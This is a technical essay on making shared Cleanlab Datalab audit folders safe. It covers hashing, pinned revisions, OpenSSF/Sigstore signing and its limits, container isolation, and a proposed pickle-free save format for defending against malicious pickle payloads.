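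A *pinned version* applies the same idea to downloads. Git identifies each saved version of a repository by a commit hash, which it calculates from the files and their history. By default, `from_pretrained` fetches the latest version of a model, but with `revision=` set to a full commit hash, it fetches that exact version or fails. A branch name or tag is not enough, because the repository's owner can point it at different files.

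Hashing is fast if the program does it at the right time. Dhekne's check took a median of 3.3 seconds for a 1 GiB file. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, found that hashing a 140 GB artifact during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, but reading it again afterwards to hash it added 53%, or about 20 minutes.

### Signing a whole folder

A *digital signature* ties a file to the holder of a secret private key, whereas a hash doesn't show who calculated it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

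The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a format called OpenSSF Model Signing. It covers a folder in four steps:

1. The signer's program hashes every file and lists the hashes with the files' paths. This list is the *manifest*.
2. The program signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file.
3. The recipient's program checks the signature on the manifest.
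4. It then hashes the recipient's files and compares them with the manifest. The check fails if any of them differ.

According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, one signature can cover weights, settings and datasets together. Nothing in the four steps requires the files to be a model, so the method should work equally well for a saved Datalab folder:

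```
model_signing sign photo_audit --signature photo_audit.sig

model_signing verify photo_audit --signature photo_audit.sig \
    --identity "$SENDER" --identity_provider "$PROVIDER"
```

By default, these commands use Sigstore, a free signing service, so people don't have to look after a private key for years. The sender logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key. The program signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log designed to expose any later change. As Sigstore's *Security model* explains, the log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid, so recipients can still check it after the certificate expires.

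The log and the identities in it are public, which may not suit a team signing internal audits. Such a team can run a private copy of Sigstore or sign with ordinary keys instead.

A signature protects only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights or packaged programs but leaving out templates and settings, which an attacker can then change. Signing and checking the entire release would have blocked the attack in that study. In the photo audit, a signature on the tables alone would not cover `datalab.pkl`, the one file that can run code.

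CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, recommends checking the signature immediately after the download and ideally again just before loading. If the folder is on a shared drive, the recipient should copy it to a local disk, check the copy and load that copy. Otherwise someone could replace a file between the check and the load.

Kliukovkin adds that the loader must refuse a folder that has no signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. Such an attacker could also substitute an older folder that the same person signed. The older folder would pass a signature check but fail a check against a pinned hash.

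### How widely people use model signing

The clearest example of regular use is NVIDIA, which has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM signs some of its Granite models but labels the feature experimental, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes automatic signing on Kaggle as an experiment. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing library in April, but the package page for an October release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still classed it as alpha software.

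Publishing signatures helps only if recipients check them. Kliukovkin found in July 2026 that signatures still had to be checked manually on the download path. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* does describe an add-on that can check them for models running on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. *Conjunctive Poisoning* reports that signing a whole release is rare on open hubs.

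There seems to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face for 2026. For comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion Git commits, although programmers could sign commits long before they could sign models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which included Hugging Face, found that requiring signatures increased their number and that people who start signing tend to continue. Model signing will probably stay uncommon while it is optional and takes extra work.

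### What a valid signature proves

Suppose the photo audit arrives with a signature, and the check succeeds. What this tells the recipient depends on how the folder became dangerous.

#### The signer's account was compromised

According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, a signature proves that someone logged in to a particular account at a particular time and signed the files, but not that this person was the account's owner or that the files are safe.

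Attackers have already used this gap against ordinary software. VentureBeat's *Valid certificates, stolen accounts* reports that 633 malicious package versions on npm, the main site for JavaScript packages, passed Sigstore's provenance check on 19 May 2026. The attacker had obtained genuine certificates through a maintainer's compromised account. Eight days earlier, Kurmi (2026) reported malicious versions of the TanStack packages with valid provenance records, which the attacker produced through the project's automated release system. Neither case involved machine-learning files, but model signing with Sigstore relies on the same kind of login.

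The public log makes such an attack harder to hide. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a tool that alerts people when their identity appears in the log unexpectedly. After an attack, investigators can search the log for everything the account signed, as Sigstore's *Don't Panic* explains. The alerts limit how long an attack can go unnoticed, but they don't help someone who loaded the folder before the alert. Two-factor login protects that person better, because it makes the account harder to steal.

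#### A stranger took over an abandoned name

In September 2025, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account and supply their own models to scripts that still used that name.

The takeover is hardest to notice when the original owner moved the model to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so scripts keep working and nobody has a reason to update them. If a stranger registers the old account name and creates a model with the same title, the redirect stops and the scripts fetch the stranger's model. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names that could be taken over this way.

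If the stranger signs the replacement model, a valid signature proves only that the stranger signed it. A script that accepts any valid signature will load the model, but one that requires the original signer's identity will reject it.

That protection also fails if someone else can take over the signing identity. In the Kaggle experiment, the hub vouched for the uploader's account. If a hub identified accounts by username and let people reuse old usernames, a stranger might be able to sign as the previous owner. The hub could prevent this by putting a permanent account number in the certificate.

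Pinning works well here, even without a signature. The stranger's repository won't contain the pinned commit unless the stranger republishes the original files, so the load will either fail or fetch the version the user chose. Unit 42 recommends pinning and, for important systems, keeping a checked copy in the team's own storage.

#### An honest colleague forwarded an infected folder

The colleague may have received the audit from someone else, signed it and passed it on. Her signature proves that she signed this version and that it hasn't changed since, but the payload still runs because it was in the folder before she signed. Dhekne's library has the same limit, since a file that was malicious when its hash was recorded will pass every later check.

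A signature from the person who first made the audit would be more useful. If that signature fails verification, someone changed the folder after its maker signed it. If it passes, the colleague didn't introduce the payload, but the maker might have. CoSAI suggests that people who modify an artifact add their own signature to the record, which would help investigators find where a problem began. It also notes that an organisation can refuse pickle files even when their signatures are valid.

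In the photo audit, signing helps most if an honest sender signs a clean folder and someone with write access to the drive later replaces `datalab.pkl`. The signature check will then fail before anyone loads the file.

### Containers and virtual machines

Isolation can limit the damage even when no one knows who made the folder. A *container* is a group of running programs with their own restricted view of the computer's files and network. It shares the computer's *kernel*, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let code escape. A *virtual machine* simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. Code can escape from that too, but it usually has fewer places to attack, so a virtual machine is the better choice for a suspicious file.

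The following command would load the photo audit in a container using Docker, a common tool for running them:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
    --cap-drop ALL --user 1000:1000 --memory 4g --pids-limit 200 \
    --mount type=bind,src="$PWD/photo_audit",dst=/audit,readonly \
    audit-tools python /app/print_results.py /audit
```

`audit-tools` is an image, a prepared set of files that includes Python, Cleanlab and a short script that loads the folder and prints the results. The team has to build it beforehand because `--network none` prevents the container from downloading anything. The container can read the audit but not change it, and can write only to temporary memory. The remaining options remove special privileges and limit how much memory and how many processes a payload can use.

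A payload can still run inside this container. It can read the audit and anything in the image, so it is better not to store passwords in the image. It can also print false results. If the team gives the container a folder for output, the payload could write another malicious pickle to it, so the team should accept only plain text or tables from the container and treat their contents as untrusted.

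Each convenience that the user adds gives the payload more to reach:

| Addition to the container | What a payload gains |
|---|---|
| Network access | It can send out the audit, fetch a larger program or attack other machines on the network |
| Cloud keys | With network access, it can use company storage and rent computers as the user |
| Home directory, read-only | It can read documents, saved keys and often browser data |
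| Home directory, writable | It can also change settings that start programs outside the container |
| Docker's control socket | It can usually take over the host by starting a container with full access |

People often mount their home directory in a container to make their files and settings available, but isolation is meant mostly to protect those files. Turning off the container's network doesn't make a writable home directory safe, because a payload can add a command to the user's shell startup file. The command will then run outside the container, with network access, when the user next opens a terminal.

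If the payload can use a cloud key, it can read the company's data over the network without escaping from the container. Leaving the key file out of the container may not be enough, because programs on rented cloud machines can often request temporary keys from an internal network address.

Unit 42's tests show that the damage a malicious model does can depend on the permissions it runs with. The researchers took over abandoned model names in two company catalogues and uploaded models with a test payload. On Google's Vertex AI, the payload ran in a dedicated container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, it gained the permissions of the *endpoint*, the service running the model, which gave the researchers initial access to the user's Azure environment. Google has since started daily scans for models whose owners have disappeared.

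### A Kaggle notebook and a laptop

Kaggle's hosted notebooks, which Digregorio and colleagues count among the site's main protections, provide some isolation without any setup. The payload in the photo audit could read the files on someone's laptop if they opened the folder there, but not if they loaded it in a hosted notebook.

Users can, however, attach private datasets and stored keys to the notebook and turn on internet access. A payload could then copy the private data and send it elsewhere, much as it could from a badly configured container. The safest notebook for an unknown folder is a new one with the internet off and nothing else attached. Uploading the audit also gives an outside company a copy, which an employer may not allow.

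Isolation protects the user only while the artifact stays inside it. Testing a file in isolation first, as XGBoost's maintainers advise, will catch crude payloads, but a payload can check for network access or cloud keys and do nothing if it finds neither. A test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the folder is safe to load on a laptop. If a team doesn't trust a pickle enough to load it normally, it should keep loading it in isolation and take out only the results it needs.

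## How a data tool can save a project without executable content

Isolation limits what a payload can reach, but a tool's developers can keep it from running on load by saving projects in data-only formats. Datalab uses pickle to save settings, tables and statistics, nearly all of which would fit in such formats. The project folder design below is an original sketch, not a plan from Cleanlab, and nobody has built or tested it.

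### What goes in each file

| What the Datalab object holds | File in the new folder |
|---|---|
| Task, label column, class names, Cleanlab version, fingerprint of the dataset | `settings.json` |
| Issue table, with the given and predicted labels | `issues.csv` |
| Summary table | `issue_summary.csv` |
| Statistics, thresholds and groups of near-duplicates | `info.json` |
| Matrices, such as the estimated rates of label errors | One `.npy` file each, with pickle off |
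| Graph of each example's nearest neighbours | `neighbours.npz`, with pickle off |

Most of this data is simple. In Cleanlab's source code, the summary table has columns for the type of fault, a score and a count. The basic statistics are the number of examples, the class names and an overall health score. CSV is enough for the tables, though for a dataset with millions of rows, Parquet would save space and keep column types.

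A few values need more care, such as Datalab's label map, a dictionary that links numbers to class names (0 to "cat", for example). JSON turns the numbers into text, so a program that looks up 0 after loading won't find it. Storing the names as an ordered list avoids this.

One photo may have three near-duplicates and the next none, and NumPy would have to store such uneven lists as an object array, which requires pickle. JSON can hold them without it. NumPy's `save` function pickles object arrays by default, so the saving code should also pass `allow_pickle=False`. An object array then causes an error when the sender saves the project, instead of when the recipient loads it.

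The issue table needs the given and predicted labels and a column of file names. Cleanlab's label check moves the labels out of the table and into `info`, so `issues.csv` currently lacks them. The rows are identified only by their position in the dataset, so if the recipient's photos are in a different order, scores will be matched to the wrong photos.

Datalab fingerprints the dataset with Python's built-in `hash` function, according to the source code for Cleanlab 2.6.2. Python provides that function for quick lookups inside a running program, and its result for text normally changes from one run to the next. A SHA-256 hash of the photos and labels, taken in a fixed order, would be the same on every machine.

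#### The neighbour graph

The largest item is often the graph that records how far each example is from its nearest neighbours. Cleanlab's documentation shows one for three examples, which Datalab stores as three plain arrays:

```
data    = [0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4]   # distances, nearest first
indices = [2, 1, 0, 2, 0, 1]               # the neighbour at each distance
indptr  = [0, 2, 4, 6]                     # where each example's entries begin
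```

Example 0 has the entries from position 0 up to, but not including, position 2. Its nearest neighbour is therefore example 2, at a distance of 0.2, followed by example 1 at 0.3.

For 10,000 photos with ten neighbours each, the three arrays take about 1.2 MB, assuming eight bytes for a distance and four for a position. A full table of distances would take 800 MB.

SciPy, a library for scientific computing, has functions that save and load these graphs as `.npz` files. SciPy's source code (2024) explicitly turns pickle off when loading them, with the comment "Make loading safe vs. malicious input".

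### The loading order

The present loader can't read the version number until it has run the pickle. The new one would start with a *manifest*, a small text file that lists the other files:

```json
{
  "format": "datalab-audit",
  "format_version": 1,
  "files": {
    "settings.json": {"bytes": 412, "sha256": "5d1f..."},
    "issues.csv": {"bytes": 731204, "sha256": "c07a..."}
  }
}
```

A real manifest would give full hashes and an entry for every file. In outline, the loader does this:

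```python
def load_folder(path):
    manifest = read_json(path / "manifest.json", max_bytes=100_000)
    stop_if_version_unknown(manifest)
    stop_if_file_names_unexpected(path, manifest, ALLOWED_NAMES)
    files = read_and_check_sizes_and_hashes(path, manifest, SIZE_LIMITS)

    values = parse_with_pickle_off(files)
    stop_if_values_are_wrong(values)
    return build_datalab(values)
```

**Version.** The format's version number is separate from Cleanlab's because most Cleanlab releases won't change the format. Woodwork, a library that records the types of a table's columns, similarly has a schema version, and it keeps the type information in a separate file (Alteryx, *Source code for woodwork.serializers.serializer_base*).

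The list of permitted file names is in the loader's code. If the loader opened whatever the manifest listed, an entry such as `../../keys.txt` could make it read a file outside the folder. The loader also rejects links to other locations and any unexpected file. For example, an old `datalab.pkl` in the folder would do nothing in the new version, but a colleague with an older version of Cleanlab would still load it.

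The loader checks each file's size before reading it, so that an enormous file can't fill the memory. It then reads the file once, and hashes and parses the same bytes. If it read the file again to parse it, someone could swap the file between the two reads.

Size limits are less useful for compressed files, which can expand to many times their size. SciPy compresses graphs by default, so the sketch saves them uncompressed and rejects compressed ones. An `.npy` file can also declare a far larger array than it contains, so the loader should compare the declared shape with the file's size before creating the array.

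The sketch parses files using only `json.loads`, the CSV reader in pandas, and the array loaders in NumPy and SciPy with pickle disabled. The internals of such functions are worth checking. MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* recommends a PyTorch format called `pt2`, but PyTorch's function for loading it unpickles parts of the file without the `weights_only` restriction. When a user forbids model code, MLflow therefore first checks that the restricted loader would accept every record in the file.

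**Values.** A file can parse correctly and still contain dangerous numbers. If someone changes an entry in `indices` to 7 in the graph of three examples, fast numerical code that doesn't check the entry may read memory outside the array. XGBoost's developers have received reports of altered JSON models causing out-of-bounds reads and crashes.

The loader should check that every neighbour exists, that scores are between 0 and 1, and that the issue table has one row per example. The summary's count for each fault should also match the number of rows flagged for that fault. An audit has a simpler structure than a model, so a fairly complete check should be possible.

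Datalab's own code creates the object from the checked values. The task named in `settings.json`, such as "classification", must be one of three that the code already supports, and any other value causes an error. No file in the folder can specify a class to import or a function to call. Keras allowed this, and it caused a lot of trouble.

### What hashes in the same folder can't do

The hashes in the manifest catch accidental damage, such as an interrupted download or a shared drive that copied only half of a file. They don't stop an attacker with write access, who can edit `issues.csv` and update its hash to match.

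The manifest does make an outside check easier. Because it contains the hash of every other file, the sender only needs to post the manifest's own hash in the team chat. A recipient who checks that hash before loading can detect a change to any file in the folder. Signing the folder would also make such changes detectable.

Without the outside check, the attacker can still falsify the audit, for example by giving mislabelled photos high scores so that nobody looks at them. That could damage a model trained on the photos, but it wouldn't give the attacker the recipient's cloud keys.

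### Parts that resist conversion

#### Fitted models

Cleanlab's outlier check stores a scikit-learn nearest-neighbour model and Cleanlab's own outlier detector as live objects in `info`. Neither is needed to read the results, because the distances and scores are already in the arrays and tables. To check new photos against the old ones, a user could refit the neighbour model from the embeddings.

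The same check may also store a function, since users can supply their own distance measure. The sketch would save a standard measure by name, such as "cosine", and look up that name in a fixed list when loading. It would leave out a user's own function.

Skops could save the neighbour model, but that would bring back a loader that builds objects from type names in a file. It would also tie the audit to one version of scikit-learn. The library's *Model persistence* page says that loading a model in a different version is unsupported, whether the user saved it with skops or pickle.

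#### Custom checks

Users can add their own checks by writing a Python class and registering it with Datalab. Cleanlab's *Creating Your Own Issues Manager* explains that each check flags and scores examples, and these results fit in the issue table like any others. A check can also put extra values in `info`. The guide's example adds a standard deviation and two arrays, which are easy to save, but a user could add any Python object.

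The saving code should convert what it can, then warn the sender about anything it left out and list the omissions in `settings.json`. A silent omission would be worse than an error, because the recipient might mistake a partial audit for a complete one.

The new folder wouldn't contain a custom check's code, but ordinary pickle doesn't save a class's code either. A recipient who wants to rerun the check already needs the Python file and can read it before running it.

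### Old folders

Every folder that people have already saved contains a pickle. Developers have four main ways to deal with these folders and with the objects that don't convert:

| Option | Can a payload run? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the object out, or refuse the folder | No | Users lose something or must recreate it |
| Require an explicit unsafe flag | Yes, with all the user's permissions | People may set the flag out of habit |
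| Allow only the types that a Datalab object needs | Only through a bug or a harmful mix of permitted functions | The list is long and changes between versions |
| Convert the folder once, in isolation | Yes, but only inside the isolated environment | Setup takes time, and the converted results may be false |

**Leaving things out** of the saved folder works for the fitted models, since users can recreate them. Refusing to open old folders at all would be harsh, but it wouldn't break a promise, because Cleanlab has never guaranteed that later versions will open them.

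**An unsafe flag** is easy to add and is reasonable for a folder that a user made and kept on their own laptop. Its name should state the danger. MLflow's setting used to be called `MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION`, which means little to someone who has never heard of pickle. Version 3.18.0 replaced it with `MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION`, which is much clearer and also covers other ways for a model to run code.

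MLflow still allows model code by default to keep existing projects working, which means the setting protects only people who know to change it. On Databricks, a commercial platform that hosts MLflow, most of the checks don't run even when a user turns them on. MLflow's reasoning is that the platform protects stored models from unauthorised changes. That works against tampering, but not against a model that was already malicious when somebody uploaded it. For Datalab, the flag should be off by default and apply to a single load.

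**An allowlist** would be long, because a Datalab object can contain pandas tables, NumPy arrays, a Hugging Face dataset, a scikit-learn model and, for photos, a CleanVision object. The list would have to cover the functions that rebuild all of these, including internal ones that other projects may rename. PickleBall might reduce the work, but someone would still have to test it on folders saved by several years of releases.

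In a **one-time conversion**, the tool loads the old pickle in a container or virtual machine, writes the new files and discards everything else. The normal loader then checks the new files as it would any untrusted files, because a payload in the pickle could have altered them during the conversion.

Skops is a useful precedent. Its `skops convert` command is separate from its load function, so nobody converts a pickle by accident. The documentation warns that the command loads the old file, but leaves users to isolate the process themselves. A converter for Datalab folders would have the same weakness on an ordinary laptop, so Cleanlab should supply a ready-made container to run it in.

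On balance, Cleanlab should refuse to load old folders by default and offer the converter, along with the flag for users who are certain that nobody else could have changed the folder. An allowlist would take the most work, and only to support a format that is being phased out.

### What the change would cost

**Compatibility.** Older versions of Cleanlab look for `datalab.pkl` and would fail on a folder in the new format, so everyone on a team would have to upgrade together. The disruption should still be smaller than for tools that save whole models. The MLflow team expects most scikit-learn users to notice nothing when pickle-free saving becomes the default, but calls it a breaking change for PyTorch users, who will have to supply an example input and won't be able to move a loaded model to a different graphics processor from the one it was saved on. These constraints don't apply to a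 Cleanlab audit, which contains results rather than a working neural network.

**Maintenance** is probably the largest drawback. With the sketch, a developer who adds a statistic to `info` has to choose a format for it, write a check and test that it saves and loads correctly, whereas with pickle they don't have to think about saving it.

Old versions of the new format also need support. The skops developers promise that it will keep loading files from its earlier formats, even formats that contained a bug, though it warns the user about those. It also has an `update` command that rewrites a file in the current format. Woodwork's schema had reached version 12.0.0. If its developers follow the usual convention of raising the first number for an incompatible change, even a description of table columns had changed incompatibly many times.

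CleanVision always reads its two tables back from CSV, so at least this part of an audit doesn't need pickle. Cleanlab could start there, but the folder would stay unsafe until it contained no pickle files.

There are no published timings for saving Datalab folders in other formats. scikit-learn lists skops as slower than the pickle-based formats but gives no figures. At the rate Dhekne measured for model files, hashing the 1.2 MB graph would take only about four milliseconds. Parsing long JSON lists is slower than reading arrays, so a dataset with millions of examples should keep its long columns in Parquet or `.npy` files. A few extra seconds of loading would matter little in an audit that takes an afternoon.

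### What users can do now

Without waiting for Cleanlab, users can avoid the pickle or limit what it can access, and the easiest step is enough for many teams.

**Share the tables and the dataset.** The sender exports the results instead of saving the Datalab object:

```python
table = lab.get_issues("label")
table.insert(0, "file", file_names)      # in the same order as the dataset
table.to_csv("label_issues.csv", index=False)
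```

The `get_issues` call returns the given and predicted labels alongside the scores, which makes this file more useful than the `issues.csv` in a saved folder. The same call with `"near_duplicate"` adds the groups of similar photos. The dataset should be shared as ordinary image files and a CSV of labels, since a pickled dataset could run code when loaded.

**Rerun the audit from shared predictions.** If the sender also shares the model's predicted probabilities as a plain array, the recipient can repeat the label check:

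```python
pred_probs = np.load("pred_probs.npy", allow_pickle=False)
lab = Datalab(data=photos, label_name="label")
lab.find_issues(pred_probs=pred_probs)
```

The recipient gets a working Datalab object without opening anyone's pickle. For checks that use embeddings, the sender can share those as another array.

The columns of `pred_probs` must follow the alphabetical order of the class names, or Datalab will compare labels with the wrong probabilities. The recipient also needs the sender's settings. In Cleanlab's tutorial, using a different number of neighbours changed how many outliers Datalab reported. If `photos` is a mistyped file path, Datalab will treat it as the name of a Hugging Face dataset and try to download it.

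If the sender has left or can't export anything, the recipient can **open the folder in an isolated container**, which gives access to everything in the old object. The container needs some setup the first time, and the recipient should take out only text and tables.

**A recipient who doesn't trust the predictions can train a new model, produce new predictions and rerun the audit.** Datalab works best with predictions for examples that the model didn't see in training. The tutorial gets these predictions by splitting the data into five parts and training five times, leaving out a different part each time. That takes moments for the tutorial's 132 examples but could take days for a large collection of photos.

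In order of effort, from least to most:

| Step | Effort | Can code in the saved folder run? | How someone could still falsify the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the tables and dataset | A few lines for the sender | No | By editing the tables or dataset |
| Rerun from shared predictions | A few lines, plus computing time | No | By editing the predictions or dataset |
| Open the folder in isolation | Some setup, then a few minutes per folder | Yes, inside the container | By editing anything in the folder |
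| Rerun with a new model | Hours or days for a large dataset | No | By editing the dataset |

The order by protection is different. Training a new model protects the most, followed by rerunning from shared predictions and then sharing tables. Isolation protects the least because it lets the payload run and does nothing about false results. Isolation makes sense mainly when the sender can't help and the recipient needs something that the folder's CSV files don't contain.
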